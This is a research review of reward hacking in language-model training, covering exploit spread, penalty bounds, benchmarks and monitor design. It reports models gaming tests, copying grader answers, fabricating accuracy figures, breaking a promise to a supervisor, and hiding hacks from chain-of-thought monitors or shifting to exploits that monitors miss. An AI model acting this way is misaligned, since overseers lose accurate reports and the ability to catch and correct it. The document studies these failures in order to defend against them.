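A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to cheat on one can change its behaviour on the rest. Li and colleagues studied this with a network of 101,706 parameters, small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. They trained it on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct product and one wrong number for each problem. In some runs the wrong number was different for each problem, and in others it was the same for all 64. The checker made the same number of errors in both cases.

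Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were exploits. Training without a KL penalty cut this to 2.5% when each exploit worked on one problem, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When one exploit worked on every problem, exploits averaged 16.0% of accepted answers across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%, and true accuracy was 84.0%. The contrast was much sharper under GRPO, where the exploits' share fell by 10 percentage points when each worked on one problem and rose by 66 points when one worked on all.

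When the wrong number passes on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give it on others, and when it fails, the model becomes less likely to. In a simplified version of Li and colleagues' theory, the net effect favours the exploit when the fraction of problems that accept it exceeds the model's overall pass rate. The fraction has to be weighted by how often the model gives that answer on each problem and how strongly the problems influence one another. When they gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an exploit no longer mattered.

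This is a second way that scarce success favours cheating. An exploit that works on a tenth of the problems can spread if the model passes only 5% of the time, but should shrink if it passes half the time. This rule covers only part of the effect. In the experiments, whether an exploit grew or shrank also depended on the learning rate, and with the largest steps, training amplified even exploits that worked on a single problem.

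A KL penalty moved the exploits' share back toward its base value, which did not always help. For exploits that worked on one problem, raising β to 0.3 removed the beneficial decline in their share and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker that had both kinds of flaw. One removed the exploit that worked everywhere, and the other removed the same number of scattered errors, so a developer who only counted errors would rate them equally. True accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

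Overwriting the tests works on every problem, whereas a weak test usually lets through wrong answers to only one. Li and colleagues suggest this difference could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether training amplifies cheating. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on better tests unchanged, and the rewarded errors did not grow over 800 steps. Nobody has measured how widely exploits are shared across problems in a full-sized language model.

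### What a penalty can guarantee

A developer usually does not know which accepted answers are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a limit that holds anyway. Let a be the base policy's pass rate. If training starts from the base policy and follows the exact gradient of the reward minus the KL penalty, then

KL divergence ≤ (1 − a)/β

rise in exploit probability ≤ √( (1 − a)/(2β) )

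The limit is very loose because it covers every possible set of errors. With a pass rate of 20% and β at 0.05, it allows a rise of 2.8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. To guarantee a rise of no more than 10 percentage points, β would have to be at least 40, and a penalty that strong would also prevent nearly all learning. For an exploit with a known base probability, the break-even formula is much more useful.

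Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot reliably find exploits by studying the training record alone. The checker returns the same verdicts whichever accepted answers are wrong, so the rewards and updates are the same too. No method that relies only on this record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. The proof does not apply to someone who understands the task and reads the answers, because they have more information.

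They therefore added audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct, and used the results to push training away from the exploits. If the audits cover every exploit the policy produces and the correction stays effective, the exploits' share q of accepted answers at time t satisfies

q(t) ≤ q(0)·e^(−λκt) + [ D/(4λκ) ]·(1 − e^(−λκt))

λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effective it is, and D is the maximum push toward exploits from the checker's reward. The initial share decays over time, but the bound stays above zero as long as the reward favours exploits.

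To test the method, they trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with only those two digits correct, so copying the hint passed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples that were 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a quarter, 95.2%.

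At the optimum under a KL penalty, correct solutions and copied hints would have stayed about equally common, but in the uncorrected runs about 98% of accepted answers were copies. This may be an instance of the sharing effect, since copying works on every prompt, although Moya and colleagues did not measure that effect.

### How closely small experiments resemble production training

Wu and Tang do not claim that production systems let models overwrite their tests, and they note that restricting permissions is usually simpler than changing the training algorithm. They also used a learning rate 70 times DAPO's. Learning rates are hard to compare across setups, but larger steps favoured exploits in Li and colleagues' small network.

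Models that can overwrite their tests do not always learn to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Khalifa and colleagues in which eight models could overwrite their test program, but only two learned to exploit this through reinforcement learning. The researchers also primed six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Evidently, a small amount of cheating in the training data can make some models likely enough to cheat that reinforcement learning then strengthens the habit. Some models also cheat without write access. Across 13 frontier models, the rate of exploiting ordinary scripted graders ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

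Larger models may behave differently, but there is little evidence on this. Wu and Tang repeated the experiment with two Qwen3 models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model cheated 79.0% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 75.2%, so doubling the size made little difference. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few went beyond 32 billion parameters. None trained agents on long tasks with an imperfect checker, probably the most important setting for current frontier models.

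A frontier model can solve most of the LeetCode problems that Phi and Llama failed, so honest reward would not be scarce on that set. But developers have little reason to keep training a model on problems it has mastered. During DAPO's training, the number of problems that the model solved on every attempt kept rising, and the filter discarded them, leaving only problems that the model still sometimes failed.

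## The cost of finding an exploit, and how capability lowers it

Training can only reinforce an exploit that the policy has already produced. If each try produces the exploit with probability p, then n independent tries produce it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. As p falls, this number grows much faster than the KL penalty, shown here for β = 0.05.

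| Base probability p | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance | Break-even gain under the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 300 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 690,000 | 3 million | 0.69 |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 300 million | 0.92 |

### The first few sightings cost the most

A single sighting rarely makes an exploit common. Suppose the exploit hinges on one rare token with starting probability p, and each sighting raises that probability by 28%, the most that DAPO's clipping allows per batch. The first sighting then takes 1/p tries on average, the second 1/(1.28p), and the third 1/(1.28²p). The total approaches about 4.6/p tries, more than 90% of which come by the tenth sighting. Smaller updates make the search longer. If each sighting raised the probability by only 1%, the total would be about 101/p, and updates on other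 answers could push the probability back down in the meantime.

A model that has learned an exploit can also return to it quickly after training has suppressed it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three known loopholes. The model took about 164 steps to reach the point where it cheated on a quarter of its answers. At around step 180, the researchers switched a copy of the model to a correct reward, and the copy's cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, the copy took only 22 steps to cheat on a quarter of its answers again.

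The correct reward had stopped the cheating, but throughout those 80 steps the model could still explain, about as often as before, how a wrong solution would get past the tests. Only random rewards made this ability decline.

In other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. Within 60 steps, the model was using the remaining one to cheat in 49% to 61% of its answers. It had probably already encountered all three loopholes, so this result is weak evidence of how fast a model would find a new one.

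### Best-of-n searches again for every answer

Best-of-n never changes the model, so finding an exploit for one prompt doesn't affect the search on the next. Every answer requires n samples, and the developer controls the amount of search by choosing n.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derived the n at which the true reward peaks. They rank all of the base policy's answers by proxy score and write u for an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. If r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward of best-of-n is

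∫ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

and it peaks where the derivative with respect to n is zero:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

A simple case gives a feel for the result. Let the true reward equal the percentile, except that the top-scoring fraction p of answers are worthless exploits. The expected true reward is then

n/(n+1) · (1 − p)^(n+1)

which peaks at roughly n = 1/√p. For an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000, the best n is about 100. The expected true reward is 0.98 there, and the exploit wins only 1% of the time. At n = 10,000 the exploit wins 63% of the time and the true reward has dropped to 0.37. The peak comes so early because another sample improves an honest answer by only about 1/n², while it adds about p to the chance of drawing the exploit.

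The expected true reward can rise, fall and rise again as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers whose proxy scores are between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top one in 100,000, and 0 for the rest. The expected true reward is then about 0.71 at n = 25, 0.01 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 1 million. A single peak is guaranteed if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. Otherwise, a developer who stops at the first decline may miss a second improvement.

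Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves the equation numerically from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. In one test, they made a proxy misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Once n reached about 50, a tuned, softer selection rule got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models as proxies, using comparisons labelled by a larger one, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. The tuned rules reached the peak true reward without the later decline, although for some proxies the best choice was not to select at all.

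Calibrating n also requires search. To learn that n should be 100 in the simple case above, the developer needs around 10,000 answers with true scores just to see the exploit once.

The softer rule picks one of the n answers at random, favoring high scores. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, get the same effect by adding random noise to every score, which also protects the people whose comparisons trained the reward model. As n grows, the result approaches the best policy under a KL penalty, with the noise scale serving as β. The break-even condition then limits exploits however many samples the developer draws. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with variance v, the selected answer's average error levels off at v/β, but keeps growing under ordinary best-of-n. Jain and colleagues estimate that reaching this regime can take over 10,000 samples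 for typical values.

### What capability changes

A more capable model may be more likely to write a working exploit, which raises p. It may find exploits with higher rewards, which raises the reward gain Δ. It may also search more efficiently, by working out where a checker is weak instead of finding the weakness by chance. But it also succeeds at more of the intended work, which lowers Δ because Δ compares the exploit with the best available alternative.

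Suppose that passing a task earns 1 point. A weak model's exploit works 30% of the time and its honest attempts work 10% of the time, so exploiting earns it 0.2 more points on average. A stronger model's exploit works 95% of the time. Exploiting earns it only 0.05 more points on a task that it solves honestly 90% of the time, but 0.75 more on a task that it solves honestly 20% of the time. The increase in capability therefore reduces the incentive to cheat on the easy task and increases it on the hard one.

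A rise in p mainly shortens the search, and a model may shorten it much further by reasoning about its checker instead of trying exploits blindly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the script that checked submissions and noticed that the script never loaded the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

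### Sudden shifts as models grow

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the agents' capability by changing their network size, training time, range of actions and quality of observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

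In some cases the change was abrupt. One agent controlled a car joining a highway, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the cars on the highway moving fast. The true reward, based on average commute time, fell sharply.

A model's behaviour can change abruptly even when its ability to use an exploit improves steadily. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the exploit's share of the best policy's output goes from 10% to 90% when its reward gain rises by 4.4β. At β = 0.05, that is only 0.22 reward units.

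*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports a similar threshold in language models. The researchers gave models of different sizes the same flawed tests and the same training budget. They also showed each model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it passed the test. The "knowledge score" below is the share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions well.

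| Qwen2.5 model size | Knowledge score | Cheating rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

Three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold precisely. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model also seem to come from a base model, and those for the 14-billion-parameter model from an instruction-tuned one. At 7 billion parameters, instruction tuning alone raised the knowledge score from 0.62 to 0.74, which would account for most of the difference between the two larger models.

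The low rate for the smallest model is also ambiguous. The paper describes that model's training as converged, but a model that has not yet found an exploit looks the same as one that never will. The 14-billion-parameter model needed 164 steps before cheating took hold. If the smallest model's p was ten times lower, the same amount of training may not have been enough.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

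Thaman's benchmark tests finished models instead of training new ones. It gives a model a command line, a Python interpreter and a realistic job, such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program or rebuilding damaged files. Each job can be done honestly but also has shortcuts. In one task, the model has to extract certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 used two calls to list the directory, find a file meant for the grader and copy the answers from it.

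Fixed rules classify each run as honest or exploitative based on its log of commands. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. Each job has a harder version with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but the same shortcuts. The table covers six of the 13 models.

| Model | Jobs done correctly | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
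| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited the tasks 23 times as often, and the gap appeared in all four kinds of task. Size cannot explain the gap, and the models differ little in honest ability. The comparison is still observational, because their post-training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning.

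Capability alone does not predict the exploit rate. Opus 4.5 and o3 did about equally well on the jobs, yet only o3 exploited the standard versions. Post-training evidently strongly influences whether a model uses the shortcuts it can find.

The harder versions keep the model and the shortcuts the same, so they isolate the effect of making an honest solution harder. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically significant individually.

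Thaman also linked jobs into chains, with each step needing the previous step's output. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became moderately more common up to four, and jumped at five, where the average rate was 8.1%. The rate then levelled off. If every step carried the same small risk of an exploit, going from four steps to five would raise the rate by only about a quarter. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first that the model cannot check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. This explanation fits all four kinds of job, though each model ran only five chains of each length.

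Thaman made the shortcuts harder to find or use with some simple changes to the environment: removing unnecessary file access, protecting the grading files, randomizing intermediate results and verifying each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the share of jobs done correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that exploits have become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved. A December 2026 news story, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both can be true, because how often a model cheats depends on its training and its ability to do the task honestly,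 as well as on its skill at finding exploits.

### Why policy size did not matter in RLHF

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize a reward model any sooner than a smaller one. The range of sizes does not explain why the coding results differed, because Gao's policies had 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, almost the same range in which cheating appeared in the Qwen models. But the Qwen models were much more capable for their size, so parameter counts are a poor measure of capability across generations.

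The kind of exploit probably matters more. A reward model can overrate an answer about tornadoes whether or not the policy knows anything about reward models. A program that fools a test suite has to run and target something the suite doesn't check. Wu and Tang's models rewrote their tests from the first step, but most of these early attempts failed. So skill raises the chance of a successful exploit more in coding than in a single-turn conversation. The agents in Thaman's benchmark can also inspect their surroundings before they act, whereas Gao and colleagues' policies saw only the prompt.

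The two studies also compared models differently. Gao and colleagues compared their policies at equal KL divergence, which leaves out how much search each policy needed to get there. The coding experiment compared models after equal amounts of training, so a model that searches faster shows more cheating. Neither study included both comparisons. Plotting cheating in the coding runs against KL divergence would show whether the larger models exploit more at a given divergence or only reach it sooner.

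### One search can serve many tasks

An exploit that works on every problem has to be found only once. Li and colleagues' small network, for example, learned one wrong answer that its checker always accepted. A broader version is the habit of working out what the grader rewards and then doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This habit is hard to discover by chance, but a model that has learned it does not need to search for each grader's flaw separately.

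A rough calculation shows when the general habit appears in training more often than an exploit that works in just one environment. Suppose a fixed number of training samples is split evenly among E environments. The specific exploit can appear in only 1/E of the samples, while the general habit can appear in any of them. If the exploit has probability p₁ in its own environment and the habit has probability p₂ in every environment, the habit appears more often once E exceeds p₁/p₂. If p₁ is one in 1,000 and p₂ is one in 100,000, that threshold is 100 environments.

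*Physics of RL*, an online essay, explores the question with a more detailed toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can still come to dominate from a lower starting probability if training is varied enough. On a log-log plot of starting probability against training variety, the boundary of the region where reward-seeking dominates is roughly a straight line. The calculation above also gives a straight line.

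Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its correlation with success. In the paper's simulations, a trait became more common when it correlated with high reward and rarer when it correlated with low reward, even though the reward function never referred to it.

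Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models act on their beliefs about what their grader rewards, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents that gave opposite accounts of what its grader rewards, then measured how differently the copies behaved. If the model ignores its grader, both copies should behave the same way.

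They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. Later checkpoints followed the grader more closely on some coding and alignment tasks. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to edit a file, but could finish its task only by editing it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

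The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking also does not always lead to cheating. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model may notice it could hardcode the answers to a test, but do the work properly because it expects a grader to catch the cheating. Such a model has already found the exploit, so only the expected penalty deters it.

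Agents that work together could also share a search. An agent that can copy a teammate's working exploit needs to do almost no searching itself, so the relevant p is the chance that at least one agent in the group finds an exploit. If each of 250 agents independently has a one-in-1,000 chance, the group's p is about 22%.

### Estimating p before an exploit appears

A developer who knew p, the probability that a sample contains an exploit, could tell whether a training run was long enough to find one. The obvious way to estimate p is to draw samples and count the exploits. If 3,000 samples contain none, we can be 95% confident that p is below one in 1,000. Showing that p is below one in a million takes 3 million samples without an exploit, which is about as many as the search for an exploit would take.

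EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to do this with far fewer samples by using importance sampling. The idea is to make the rare event common and then correct for having done so. Suppose that a model starts its reasoning with a certain line of thought once in a million attempts, and that half of the answers that follow are exploits. A second model starts with that line 1% of the time. The researchers let the second model write the opening and the first model finish, then multiply each exploit they find by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 1/10,000. The estimate is

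0.01 × 0.5 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 2 million

which is correct, and several thousand samples are enough to get close to it.

The second model has to write openings that lead to exploits but that the first model could plausibly have written. EleutherAI made one by fine-tuning a copy of the first model on cheating solutions without reasoning. When this copy reasoned before answering, its reasoning often kept the original model's style but led toward an exploit. EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b, using coding problems whose checkers had known flaws, and compared the estimates with exploit rates from direct sampling.

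| Training checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates were up to 100,000 times too low. A developer who trusted the first estimate would have expected the search to take about 330 million tries, when about 3,400 would have been enough. Later estimates were too high and exceeded 100%, which can happen when a few samples carry very large weights.

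The early estimates failed because the second model's openings began with a plan to exploit, while most of the early exploits were accidents. Of the 56 exploits that the researchers examined at checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploits.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases where an exploit's rate later passed 10% from the ten where it did not. But eight of those ten came from models that EleutherAI had never trained to cheat, so the task was much easier than predicting what a single reinforcement learning run will do. The experiment also used only supervised fine-tuning, so it involved no search for reward.

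Direct questions about known exploits may give a better warning. In the 14-billion-parameter coding runs of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the knowledge score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before cheating took hold. Checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time but had high knowledge scores averaged a 37% cheating rate 20 steps later. Those that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%. Both methods start from the developer's existing examples of exploits, so neither can estimate p for a flaw nobody has noticed.

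## Oversight as an expected cost

A KL penalty applies to an exploit whether or not anyone notices it, while oversight penalizes an exploit only when a person or a program catches it. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in these terms in 1968. In his account, an offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected punishment, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Policing is expensive and larger fines cost very little, so an authority can in principle save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more.

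### How much detection is enough

Suppose that an undetected exploit earns 1, a detected one costs a fine of F, and honest work earns s on average. If overseers catch a fraction q of exploits, the average exploit earns (1 − q) − qF. Exploiting pays when

q < (1 − s)/(1 + F)

In terms of the margin, the reward gain is 1 − s. The loss from detection is 1 + F, because the exploiter forfeits the point and pays the fine. The table gives the detection rate at which exploiting stops being worthwhile.

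| Average honest reward s | No fine | F = 1 | F = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 20% |

With a penalty of 1 for each caught exploit, overseers must catch 10% of exploits to deter them on a task where honest work earns 0.8, but 40% where it earns 0.2. Oversight therefore also gets harder when honest work earns less. On a task that the model never solves, a monitor that cancels the reward without adding a penalty has to catch every exploit.

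Becker's offender can respond to the threat of a penalty, but training responds only to rewards and penalties that occur. Suppose each exploit gains slightly less than 1 point of reward, and overseers catch one exploit in 1,000 and penalize it 1,000 points. Exploits then lose slightly on average, which should deter exploitation. But there is a 90% chance that overseers miss all of the first 100 exploits, and training reinforces each of them.

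GRPO also limits the effect of large penalties, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer out of 16 is penalized and the other 15 get equal rewards, the penalized answer gets an advantage of −3.9 whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. Raising the penalty is therefore a poor substitute for catching more exploits.

False alarms weaken deterrence as well. If overseers subtract 1 + F from every answer they flag, and they flag a fraction f of honest answers, exploiting pays when

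q − f < (1 − s)/(1 + F)

Deterrence depends only on the difference between the rate at which a monitor flags exploits and the rate at which it flags honest answers. A monitor that flags 90% of exploits and 50% of honest answers deters no better than one that flags 40% of exploits and no honest answers.

### Penalizing or discarding flagged answers

Researchers tested both uses of a monitor on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in an environment much like Wu and Tang's, where the model could overwrite the tests for its code. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. Without oversight, it found the loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated on about 79% of test problems.

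In some runs the researchers subtracted a penalty of 3 points from flagged answers, the same amount that a passing answer earned. In others they screened flagged answers out, so that those answers had no effect on the update. They ran each combination with three random seeds and compared several monitors:

- a perfect monitor, which checked each answer against the original tests
- the same monitor with its verdicts randomly flipped, to bring its accuracy down to 90% or 70%
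- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the code

With the perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating near zero and screening kept it to 0.9%. Both also produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the loophole, though the researchers could not explain why. Screening was less reliable with the other monitors. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs but in only one penalty run.

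Part of the reason is that screening never makes an exploit worse than an honest failure. Screening also removes flagged answers from the batch, so when a monitor flags most answers, the few exploits it misses dominate the update.

Less accurate monitors also damaged coding ability more. At equal accuracy, penalties reduced it by about 2.3 percentage points more than screening did. GRPO gives one reward to a whole answer, so a mistaken penalty discourages everything in that answer, including the good code.

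The single penalty run that failed had the monitor with 90% accuracy, and its failure follows from the detection inequality. Each answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing. A flagged exploit lost those 3 points and ended up with 0.5, the same as an honest failure, so F was zero. The average exploit therefore earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than the 0.5 for a failed honest attempt. On problems that the model could not solve, cheating still paid. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. Any penalty above about 3.3 would have been enough, though larger penalties do more harm when the monitor is wrong.

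The inequality predicts more failures for the monitor with 70% accuracy, but none of its three penalty runs rose above 20% cheating. Perhaps the noisier reward slowed the exploit's spread until training ended at step 200, or the low rates were due to chance in the choice of seeds.

The probe is another exception. It was right about only 80% of answers during training, yet penalties based on it kept cheating at zero in all three runs. Random flips let every kind of exploit through at the same rate, whereas a real monitor may catch the most common exploit nearly every time and make its mistakes on other answers. The researchers suggest that the probe also detected early signs of cheating. The judge's accuracy fell to about 50%, but it still caught 85% to 95% of the exploits, and its penalties worked, though they considerably reduced coding ability.

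### Training an auditor against a cheater

A fixed monitor catches only the exploits that its designers anticipated. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains the monitor, called the "auditor", against a second model, the "hacker", that searches for new exploits. The hacker earns reward for answers that a fixed reward model scores highly and that the auditor classifies as genuine. The auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to learn to separate the hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred.

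In the second stage the auditor stays fixed while an ordinary policy trains. The policy's reward is

reward model score × A^γ

where A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward. In one test, genuine answers received an average A of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. Squaring these gives about 0.79 and 0.04, so a γ of 2 leaves a genuine answer most of its reward and an exploit almost none. The multiplication makes sense only if scores are positive, because it would move a negative score up toward zero and reward the flagged answer.

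The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The sycophancy rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees. For the "retrained reward model" column, Beigi and colleagues used the hacker's answers to improve the reward model once, without an auditor.

| | Before RLHF | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
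| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answers that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced exploits but also removed much of the gain from training. The auditor reduced exploits further with little loss of helpfulness, and the policy solved slightly more coding problems.

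Test gaming nevertheless remained almost five times as common as before RLHF. At the best setting for code, exploits kept 7.3% of their reward and genuine answers kept 80.5%. If both started with the same score and a failed attempt earned nothing, exploiting would still earn more reward on average wherever honest work succeeded less than about 9% of the time (0.073/0.805). Success rates on many hard programming problems could be that low, which might explain the remaining gaming. Beigi and colleagues did not report gaming by difficulty, so this explanation is untested.

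The auditor is probably less accurate than its best figures suggest. On a test set of high-scoring answers, it misclassified between 4% and 9% of each group. In another test, it ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 82% of the time on average. Error rates of 4% to 9% would imply a better ranking than that, so the two tests must differ in difficulty. GPT-4 also decided which answers counted as gaming the tests, and exploits that it missed do not appear in the table.

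The auditor's skill only partly carried over to other kinds of exploit. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer to and from code was close to chance, with 55% to 62% of rankings correct. The habit of exploiting transferred more easily. Training a hacker only to game coding tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. An auditor trained on all three kinds together worked almost as well on each as a specialized one.

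### When avoiding detection pays better than honest work

The detection inequality treats q as a fixed number, but exploits differ in how easy they are to catch. A penalty lowers the reward for exploits that overseers notice, so training can make the policy more honest or shift it toward exploits that overseers miss.

Suppose an exploit has two versions, and either one earns 1 if undetected and −1 if caught. Overseers catch the first 95% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so the versions earn −0.9 and 0.6 on average, respectively. If honest work earns 0.2, only the second version beats it. If the base policy uses the first version 99 times out of 100, a check before training would show a detection rate of 94%, far above the 40% at which exploiting earns no more than honest work. Training would still favour the second version, and the detection rate would drop toward 20%.

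A fine above 3 would make the second version unprofitable too. But no fine deters a version that overseers never catch, and raising the fine widens the gap in reward between detectable and undetectable exploits. A developer therefore needs to know the detection rate for the exploit that is hardest to catch, which is also the one least likely to appear in a test set.

The Qwen3-4B runs contain a hint of this shift. Among the runs with a probe or judge, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training in those where cheating took over, and changed little in the rest. There were too few runs to show that the policy had learned to avoid the monitor.

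The problem also affects monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o could catch reward hacking by o3-mini, a stronger model, much more effectively by reading its reasoning than by watching only its actions and outputs. Including such a monitor in the reward improved the agents under light optimization, but under heavier optimization they kept exploiting the tasks and stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

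A more recent example comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written reasoning had affected its reward. Over the course of training:

- hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent
- signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent
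- the share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

If the signs in the solutions fairly reflect the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

In a comparable run whose reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model discussed its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so Google attributes the decline to the pressure on the reasoning. This is one small run and one comparison, but the model had a clear incentive to leave hacks out of its reasoning. Doing so lowered the chance of a penalty and kept the hack's reward, whereas solving the task honestly could have meant giving up that reward.

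Developers must therefore choose whether a good monitor should affect the reward. If it does, it can deter exploits, but training also puts optimization pressure on whatever the monitor relies on. If it doesn't, it deters nothing during training but gives a more trustworthy count of exploits.

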